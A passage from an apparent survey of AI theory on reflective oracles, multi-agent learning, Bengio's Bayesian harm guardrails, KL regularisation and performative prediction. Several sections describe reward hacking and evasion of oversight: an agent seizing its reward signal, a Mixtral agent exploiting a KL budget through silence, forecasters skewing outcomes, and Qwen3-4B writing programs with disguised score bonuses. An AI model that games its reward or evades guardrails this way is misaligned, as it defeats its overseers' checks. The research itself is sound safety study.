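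A function that a program can approximate in this way is called limit-computable. The program can stop at any time and give its current answer, which will be close to the right one if it has run long enough, but nobody can tell in general how long that is.

A reflective oracle answers questions about what programs output, but it can't be used to decide whether they halt. Suppose some method could extract halting answers from any reflective oracle. Applied to the limit-computable oracle, it would show when the search had settled, so a program could calculate the oracle's answer probabilities in finite time. A new liar program could then calculate the probability that the oracle will answer 1 about it, and output 0 if that probability is above one half and 1 otherwise. This program tosses no coins, so its output is certain and the oracle has to predict it with certainty. But the program then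 outputs the opposite of the prediction, which is a contradiction. The first liar program caused no contradiction because it could only draw one random answer at a time, so the oracle could answer consistently by tossing a coin.

### A class that contains its best responses

Leike and colleagues fix a reflective oracle and consider the class of all policies that a program with access to it can carry out. This class contains every computable policy, including tit-for-tat and randomised policies. It also contains a Bayes-optimal policy for every prior over the class whose weights a program can approximate from below, such as a prior that favours short programs.

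The best responses stay in the class because an agent can use the oracle to choose its action. Suppose action α is worth 0.7 in expected future reward and β is worth 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.6 and asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds one half. It takes α if the oracle answers 1 and β if it answers 0. If the two actions are worth the same, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm. An ordinary program that compared ever finer estimates of two equal values would never finish. Since the agent is a program that consults the oracle, the other agents' priors already include it.

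This construction had to avoid several impossibility theorems. John Nachbar had proved that no class of policies can satisfy four attractive conditions at once. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) explain in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the oracle class violates one of these, purity. Purity requires every randomising policy to have a deterministic counterpart in the class that only takes actions the original takes with appreciable probability. But one policy in the class queries the oracle at step t for what the t-th program on a list would do, then does the opposite, so it differs from every deterministic policy on the list at some step.

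Dean Foster and Peyton Young gave a different argument. If each pay-off is changed by a small random real number, two actions almost never have equal value, so rational players have no reason to randomise. In a game where predictable players lose, they then either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit their predictions. The oracle construction avoids this problem because it has only countably many games and policies, which excludes arbitrary real-valued perturbations.

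### Bayesian agents that never find out

A grain of truth isn't enough if the agents don't know what game they are playing. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and the first wins if the sides match and the second wins otherwise. In the example by Leike and colleagues, the first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the second always shows heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. Either player could win every round by responding to the other's pattern.

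Both players can still be Bayesian agents whose hypotheses include the truth. Each has a prior that any departure from its routine very probably leads to "hell", a state with no further reward. The routine earns some reward, so neither player thinks a departure is worth the risk. As a result, neither ever collects evidence that hell doesn't exist, and their play never approaches an equilibrium.

A Thompson sampler does collect this evidence. It draws a random hypothesis from its posterior, acts for a time as if that hypothesis were true, then draws again. A player who gives the hell hypothesis a posterior probability of 99 per cent will still act on some other hypothesis about once in a hundred draws. If that leads the player to leave the routine and nothing terrible happens, the player has evidence against hell.

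*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016), the companion paper at UAI, analyses this method for a single agent. The agent follows each hypothesis it draws for one effective horizon, which is long enough to cover nearly all of the discounted future. If each step counts 99 per cent as much as the one before, covering 99 per cent of the discounted future takes 459 steps. The required coverage rises towards 100 per cent over time, so the agent follows each hypothesis for longer. It needs to do so because some hypotheses can only be tested by a long run of consistent actions.

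The theorem establishes that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable list of environments that includes the true one, even if the agent can't see everything relevant or return to earlier situations. Optimality in mean requires only that the expected shortfall tend to zero, so bad stretches can recur forever if they become ever less likely.

Asymptotic optimality doesn't count losses from past mistakes. A Thompson sampler may enter a low-reward situation it can't escape, and its performance from then on is still optimal because nothing better is possible. The paper also shows that regret, the total reward the agent loses compared with following the best policy from the start, grows more slowly than time if we also assume the agent can recover from its mistakes. The average loss per step then approaches zero. An agent that explores in this way would be a poor choice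 wherever some mistakes are irreversible.

Together, the two papers give the main result for several agents. In any computable environment with any number of players, if all players use Thompson sampling over the oracle class, then for every ε the probability that a given player is within ε of its best response tends to 1. The players don't need to know the game, or even that other players exist. They may still be wrong about how others would react to moves that nobody makes, since they never see those reactions. The proofs are in Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

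### What MIRI wanted from it

MIRI wanted a decision theory for agents of comparable intelligence. Game theorists could already model a strong player who understands a weaker one. MIRI argued that reflective oracles also make it possible to describe games between several copies of AIXI, and that the agents in these games reach equilibrium by their own reasoning, so the theorist no longer has to assume it.

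Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein were at MIRI when the paper appeared. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, also in the UAI 2016 proceedings, had a MIRI-affiliated author, Stuart Armstrong, but the companion paper came from researchers at the Australian National University, the University of Alberta and Google DeepMind. The earlier work on reflective oracles appeared outside UAI. *Reflective Oracles* was a MIRI technical report, with a short version at a 2015 logic workshop in Taipei, and Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor published the first application to AIXI at a conference on artificial general intelligence the same year.

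### One oracle for everyone

The agents are not practical to build. The search for an oracle has no known stopping point, and its tables grow very quickly. With ten queries and answers in steps of 1/1,024, there are about 10³⁰ possible tables, although the search can skip most of them. Each agent must also keep a posterior over infinitely many programs and plan for each. Leike and colleagues describe their solution as purely theoretical and point to limit-computability as a reason to hope for practical approximations. Limit-computability gives no bound on the running time, so it is only a modest reason for hope.

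The assumption that all the players consult the same oracle is harder to defend. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road have to keep to the same side, and each chooses by asking an oracle what the other will do. A reflective oracle can have both keep left or both keep right. Either is consistent, but the drivers crash if they use different oracles that pick different sides. Assuming a shared oracle therefore assumes some of the coordination that the theory was supposed to explain. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, call the assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people in general. They suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture, or for the parts of a single mind.

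Their paper, published outside UAI, also fills a gap in the 2016 work. Kalai and Lehrer studied Bayesian players in a known, repeated game, while the 2016 proofs mainly covered Thompson samplers in unknown games. Wyeth and colleagues write that the 2016 paper did not entirely correctly formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. They construct a single policy in the oracle class that serves as a prior over the whole class. For each policy in the class, this prior gives any sequence of actions at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the policy gives it. Bayesian players with this prior eventually play almost as they would in an ε-Nash equilibrium. They need no added exploration and don't have to know that the others are Bayesian.

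In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up showing heads and tails about equally often. This is surprising, because a Bayesian agent never needs to randomise to act optimally given its beliefs. Here the randomness comes from the oracle, which breaks ties between equally good actions.

Wyeth and colleagues also correct a detail about Thompson sampling. The sampler needs a prior whose weights add up to one, but the weights 2^(−K), which favour short programs, add up to less, so a draw could return no hypothesis. They then apply the oracle to an agent called Self-AIXI, which predicts its own future actions as though they were another player's, instead of planning them. Its designers had assumed that the agent's own policy was among its hypotheses about itself, and the oracle class makes this true.

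### Two papers from 2026

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes AIQI, an agent that also relies on self-prediction. AIXI is model-based, meaning that it predicts what the world will do and plans accordingly. AIQI has no model of the world and instead predicts the total discounted reward that will follow each available action, given how it will itself behave later. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except that it occasionally acts at random.

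The main theorem is that for any ε above zero, one can set AIQI's parameters so that, with probability one, its future reward eventually stays within ε of the best attainable. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, each step's reward counts 90 per cent as much as the previous step's, and ε is 0.1, it is enough for the agent to predict returns over 66 steps, round them down to the nearest thousandth, and act at random once in a thousand steps. The randomness is essential, since Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2011 that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can meet this standard for every ε below a quarter.

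The theorem assumes a grain of truth even when the environment contains no other agents. AIQI's hypotheses must include the true distribution of its future rewards, which depends on its future actions and therefore on its own predictions. Kim and Lee use a reflective oracle to meet this condition. They also prove that several AIQI agents converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium if each meets the condition.

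AIQI learns on-policy, like Sarsa. Kim and Lee show that it can fail when it has to learn from another policy's data, even where AIXI would succeed. If Orseau and Armstrong's reasoning about Sarsa applies to AIQI, interruptions would probably distort what it learns unless it is modified as they modified Sarsa.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) addresses whether a capable agent needs a model of the world, proving that under certain conditions an observer can recover one from the agent's choices. The agent faces many small bets of the form "if you take action a in state s a total of n times, will you land in state s′ more than k times?" It commits to an answer and then carries out the attempts. Its regret on a bet is the fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible.

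If the average regret over all such bets is at most δ, an observer can estimate the world's transition probabilities from the agent's answers alone. For one choice of the theorem's free parameter, the average error is at most about 1.73/√n + 1.5δ, plus a term that shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of attempts per bet. With 10,000 attempts per bet and an average regret of 1 per cent, the bound is roughly 0.03. The theorem assumes that the world has finitely many states, that the agent sees them all and can reach any state from any other, and that the world's rules never change.

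Nayebi has a separate result for agents that see only part of their situation. Suppose two histories look the same at the last step but call for opposite, confident bets. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish them must do badly on at least one, so an agent with low regret must remember the difference. Yes-or-no bets can't reveal the agent's exact probabilities in this setting, but an observer can recover them by repeating a bet against lotteries with different odds.

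The two papers are compatible because their agents have different tasks. AIQI pursues one reward and needs no explicit model, whereas Nayebi's agent must succeed at a family of goals that together test every transition. If the family leaves out some part of the world, the theorem doesn't show that the agent must know anything about that part.

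## Using prediction as a safeguard

One system can predict the consequences of an action that another system would take. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose using a Bayesian predictor as a guardrail, a run-time check that rejects an action when its estimated probability of harm is too high. Developers can't test an agent in every situation beforehand, so the guardrail checks each action as it comes up.

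The true hypothesis about the world is unknown, and hypotheses that fit the data equally well may give different estimates of the danger. Bengio and colleagues compare them to a committee of wise people in which one unidentified member has the correct theory. A vote fails if that member is in the minority. Always deferring to the most worried member is safe but would block most actions, because someone will usually expect a disaster. The guardrail therefore searches for a hypothesis that is both cautious and plausible.

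### Choosing the hypothesis

Given the data D and a proposed action x, the guardrail selects the hypothesis τ that maximises

P(τ | D) × P(harm | x, τ, D)

It then uses that hypothesis's probability of harm as its estimate of the risk. Suppose an office mail robot plans a shortcut through a loading bay, and the guardrail rejects any action with an estimated risk above 10 per cent.

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
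|---|---|---|---|
| The bay is empty at this hour | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Forklifts sometimes cross it | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| Forklift drivers can't see the robot | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.050 |

The hypothesis that the forklift drivers can't see the robot has the largest product, so the estimate is 0.5 and the guardrail rejects the shortcut. The plain posterior average is the sum of the products, 0.086, which would allow the shortcut. If the drivers can't see the robot, the average understates the risk almost sixfold, but if the bay is empty, the cautious estimate is fifty times too high and the robot takes an unnecessary detour.

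The first theorem covers independent, identically distributed data, such as repeated rolls of one die. It assumes a countable list of distinct hypotheses that includes the true one with a positive prior. With probability one, the cautious estimate then eventually stays at or above the true probability of harm. This happens because the true hypothesis eventually has the highest posterior, so any other hypothesis with a larger product of posterior and harm probability must have a higher harm probability.

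The theorem doesn't specify how much data this takes, and the estimate can be too low until then. If the three posteriors were 0.68, 0.30 and 0.02, the second hypothesis would have the largest product, so the estimate would be 0.1. The robot could then go ahead even if the true risk was 0.5.

An agent's data are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. The second theorem does not assume independence, and it uses a different rule. The guardrail ranks the hypotheses by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it. The estimate is the highest probability of harm among the hypotheses kept. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never below the true probability of harm, for any action at any time.

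This works because the posterior of the true hypothesis rarely falls far below its prior. The probability that it ever falls below δ times the prior is at most δ. If each hypothesis about the loading bay started with a prior of one third, and the designer accepts a 5 per cent chance of failure, α must be below 1/60, or about 0.0167. With α at 0.016, the guardrail keeps the third hypothesis even when its posterior is 0.02, so the robot stays out of the bay.

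When the set of hypotheses is large, α has to be very small, so the guardrail has to take some very far-fetched hypotheses into account. With a million equally likely hypotheses, α would have to be below 0.00000005.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a visible list of ten zeros and ones, and the machine has a hidden list of the same length. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where both lists have a one, and each pull adds random noise. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, few enough for a computer to calculate the posterior exactly.

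If a reward exceeds a certain limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The limit is roughly the best arm's average reward, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes. For comparison, the experiment also includes a guardrail that uses the plain posterior average and one that is given the hidden list.

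A threshold of 10 per cent per pull was too lax even for the cheating guardrail, since 25 pulls at that risk would end in an explosion 93 per cent of the time. At strict enough thresholds, the cheating guardrail had almost no explosions and the plain average had none. The performance of the guardrail from the second theorem depended heavily on α. With α near 0, it blocked almost everything, so the agent was safe but earned little. With α near 1, it blocked very little and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did a little better or a little worse than the plain average. The guardrail from the first theorem was about as strict as the second with a low α, although the data violated the first theorem's assumptions.

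With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the second theorem's guarantee holds only if α is below 0.00005, which makes the guardrail extremely strict. The experiment gives little reason to prefer this guardrail to the plain average in this game. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a human mentor could show the agent which actions are harmless.

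### What the guardrail needs

Both theorems assume a grain of truth among the guardrail's hypotheses. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the paper, argues that this assumption is circular. Checking it would require verifying that the system's hypotheses describe the world well enough to predict harm, which is much of what the guarantee was supposed to provide.

Bengio and colleagues themselves show what can go wrong when the true hypothesis is not among those considered. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only hypotheses are that it lands heads 60 per cent or 40 per cent of the time. The posterior swings forever between near-certainty in one hypothesis and near-certainty in the other.

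Their partial reply is that, with independent data, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth overall. But such a hypothesis could predict ordinary days very well and still be wrong about a rare disaster. They also hope to find bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong, so that no single hypothesis has to describe the whole world.

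Exact posteriors cannot be computed for any realistic set of hypotheses. Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that neural networks can learn to estimate them, and that more computing power would bring the estimates closer to the exact values without more data, so the guardrail could become safer as computers improve. Using it would still require finding the cautious hypothesis quickly enough for each decision and correcting for the network's errors. An agent seeking approval for its actions might learn to exploit those errors, and Bengio leaves open how to prevent this.

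The guardrail also needs a definition of harm. Bengio hopes that a system can learn to interpret instructions in ordinary language and assign probabilities to their possible meanings. But "harm occurred" and "the sensors recorded harm" give identical predictions as long as the sensors work. If someone or something tampers with them, the new data will favour the second meaning. With a small enough α, the guardrail would probably keep both meanings until tampering occurs, so it could block the first attempt if the correct hypothesis counts tampering as harm.

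The guardrail is part of Bengio's wider "Scientist AI" programme, which aims to build a powerful predictor with no goals of its own. The critical note points out, and the programme's proposal concedes, that people could easily turn such a predictor into an agent by adding scaffolding, software that uses its predictions to choose actions. No theorem about training can rule this out. The objection applies more to the wider programme than to the harm bound, which assumes an agent to check, but the operator could just as well remove the guardrail.

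### Keeping an agent close to a predictor

Developers of language models already use predictors to restrain agents. They first train a model to predict text written by people, then use reinforcement learning to increase a reward, such as a score based on human ratings. The reward is imperfect, so they often add KL regularisation, a training penalty for moving a policy's action probabilities away from those of a trusted policy. In practice, the original predictor stands in for the trusted policy, and the new policy π maximises

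expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_base)

KL(π ‖ π_base) is the average of log(π(y)/π_base(y)) over the outputs y that the new policy produces, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) explains that the best policy gives each output its original probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

An unlikely output can become common under the new policy, though an impossible one stays impossible. Suppose the predictor gives a bad reply a probability of one in a thousand, and the reward is 1 for that reply and 0 for all others. The new policy then gives the bad reply about 0.3 per cent of the time with β at 1, and 96 per cent of the time with β at 0.1.

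Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, argue that the penalty may not restrain an advanced agent if the predictor is a Bayesian imitation of trusted people. They start from the premise that almost maximal reward is dangerous when the reward only roughly matches what people want. A capable agent's surest way to keep its reward high may be to take control of the reward signal and stop anyone from taking it back.

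The next premise is that an imitator can't predict with certainty what people would do in an unfamiliar situation, so it has to give some probability to actions they would never take. The agent can exploit this. Suppose the trusted people never take some action, the imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand, and the agent takes it one time in a thousand. The agent isn't penalized because it matches the imitator exactly, but its KL divergence from the people is infinite.

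The remaining premises are about simplicity. "Do whatever brings the most reward" takes little code to specify, even if carrying it out is complicated. An imitator whose prior favours short programs, as AIXI's does, needs more evidence to rule out simple behaviour than complex behaviour.

The main theorem combines these premises. For every hypothesis about how the people behave, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and predicts reward-maximising behaviour afterwards. If the second hypothesis has a program Δ bits longer, its prior is at least 2^(−Δ) times as large as the first's. Since the event has never happened, the data cannot distinguish the two. When it does happen, the imitator must assign the reward-seeking behaviour at least a 2^(−Δ) share of its probability, so the agent can switch to that behaviour while diverging from the imitator by about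 Δ bits in total.

The extra code has to recognise the event, define the reward and compute a target for that reward. If this took only 30 bits, the imitator would assign the switch a probability of at least about one in a billion. The switch would then add at most 30 bits, or about 21 nats (the unit based on natural logarithms), to the agent's KL divergence from the imitator, no matter how long the agent then pursued reward.

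More training data would help very little, because as the record grows, the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The agent could imitate people until such an event occurs and save its KL budget for switching away from imitation.

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open-weight language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher talking to a student. The unmodified Mixtral played the student and also served as the base policy. The agent's reward was another model's score for how positive the student's replies were. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), with a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

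The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and short exchanges left room for more of them. It used much of its budget early on to establish the silence and then needed little to maintain it. Doubling the length of the conversation without raising the budget didn't make empty messages less frequent, and with 20 nats it made them more frequent. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original model's teaching to that of the 10-nat agents in 85 per cent of comparisons and to that of the 20-nat agents in 89 per cent.

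A budget of 10 nats is enough to make something that happens once in about 22,000 conversations happen every time. Cohen and colleagues thought it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding to a student with silence. If they are right, the agent moved further from human behaviour than from the model of it. The experiment supports the premises about imitators, but it doesn't test whether maximising reward is simple in general, because silence was simple for reasons specific to this case. Mixtral also isn't an exact Bayesian predictor.

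Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about what a person would do, chosen by the same α rule as in the harm guardrail, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one hypothesis gives left a probability of 0.7 and right 0.3, and another gives each 0.5. The imitator then picks left with probability 0.5 and right with probability 0.3, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability, 0.2.

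As long as the set includes the true hypothesis, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do. An agent within a given KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the people. The probability of asking for help tends to zero over time. But nobody knows how to approximate this imitator well for a large language model, and an agent tied closely to human behaviour may not be able to do much that people can't. Having to wait for an answer would also be a problem in an emergency.

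### When a forecast changes the outcome

A system that only makes predictions can still influence the world if people act on them. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., UAI 2023) studies how this affects a forecaster's incentives. A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting its true beliefs, but only if the forecast can't affect the outcome. When it can, an honest forecast has to be a fixed point, meaning it is still correct after people react to it.

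Suppose a newspaper's AI forecasts a run on a bank, and each extra percentage point in the forecast makes the run 0.4 points more likely. Suppose also that 60 per cent is the only fixed point, meaning the only forecast that equals the probability it produces. Under the quadratic score, a common scoring rule, reporting 60 per cent scores 0.52 on average. Reporting 80 per cent raises the real probability to 68 per cent and scores 0.536. That forecast is 12 points too high, but it also makes the outcome easier to predict, which raises the average score by more than the error lowers it.

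Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids this problem in every case. With two possible outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, a special rule can make the error as small as desired. However, the stakes must then vary enormously, so a human expert might lose cents for a mistake near one probability and millions of dollars for the same mistake near another. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average distance between the forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, on a scale where two certain but different outcomes are about 1.4 apart.

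Honest forecasts can also be harmful. In another version of the bank example, 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all fixed points. The quadratic score is equally good at 10 and 90 and worse at 60, and an honest forecast of 90 per cent would help cause the run. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest training the forecaster as though its forecasts had no influence, observing the new outcomes, and repeating. Under suitable conditions this leads to a fixed point without rewarding the forecaster for choosing a particular one, but it could still end at 90 per cent.

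In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) consider forecasts conditioned on the variables through which they influence the outcome. For example, a forecaster could predict whether the bank will fail given how many customers withdraw their money. The correct answer then no longer depends on the forecast, but they prove that standard scoring rules still fail to elicit it.

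### Likelihood hacking

A system can also raise its prediction score without changing the world or predicting it any better. In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write probabilistic programs, which are statistical models written as code. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that each program reported for the data. A valid model's probabilities for all possible data sets must add up to one, but common programming languages don't enforce this. Likelihood hacking means writing a program whose probabilities don't add up to one.

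For example, three coin flips have eight possible results, and a model of fair coins gives each a probability of 1/8. A program that multiplies every answer by 100 would report 12.5 for each result. Its score would be much higher, although it had learned nothing about the coins.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in two runs of 29 and 28 steps, with about 800 programs per step and no KL regularisation. By the fifth step, one of the eight programs they checked in each run had an invalid total. Some programs added a bonus to their own score under a harmless name such as "regularisation". The logarithm of a probability can't be above zero, but of the roughly 17,000 valid programs in each run, 64 in the first and 42 in the second scored above zero. The trick appeared early but had not become the model's usual method by the end of training.

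Karwowski and colleagues prevent the trick with three restrictions on the programming language. A program must score each data point exactly once, can't add arbitrary bonuses, and can't add probability distributions together without rescaling them. They prove that every program in the restricted language has a total of one, so raising the expected score on new data always brings the model closer to the true distribution.

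A checker based on these restrictions, written for the programming language PyMC, rejected all 20 exploits in a test set and accepted a program with no exploit. All 20 came from the highest-scoring programs, so other exploits might get past it. The restrictions also exclude some legitimate models. Of 1,163 existing models that the researchers collected, mostly written in the language Stan, 62 per cent fitted a restricted version of Stan with little or no change.

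A harm guardrail would be vulnerable to the same trick if its hypotheses were programs written by an AI. The highest reward in these experiments was 20 nats, a cap the researchers had imposed. A bonus of that size would multiply a program's weight under Bayes' rule by about 485 million, which could push the true hypothesis out of the guardrail's set of plausible hypotheses.
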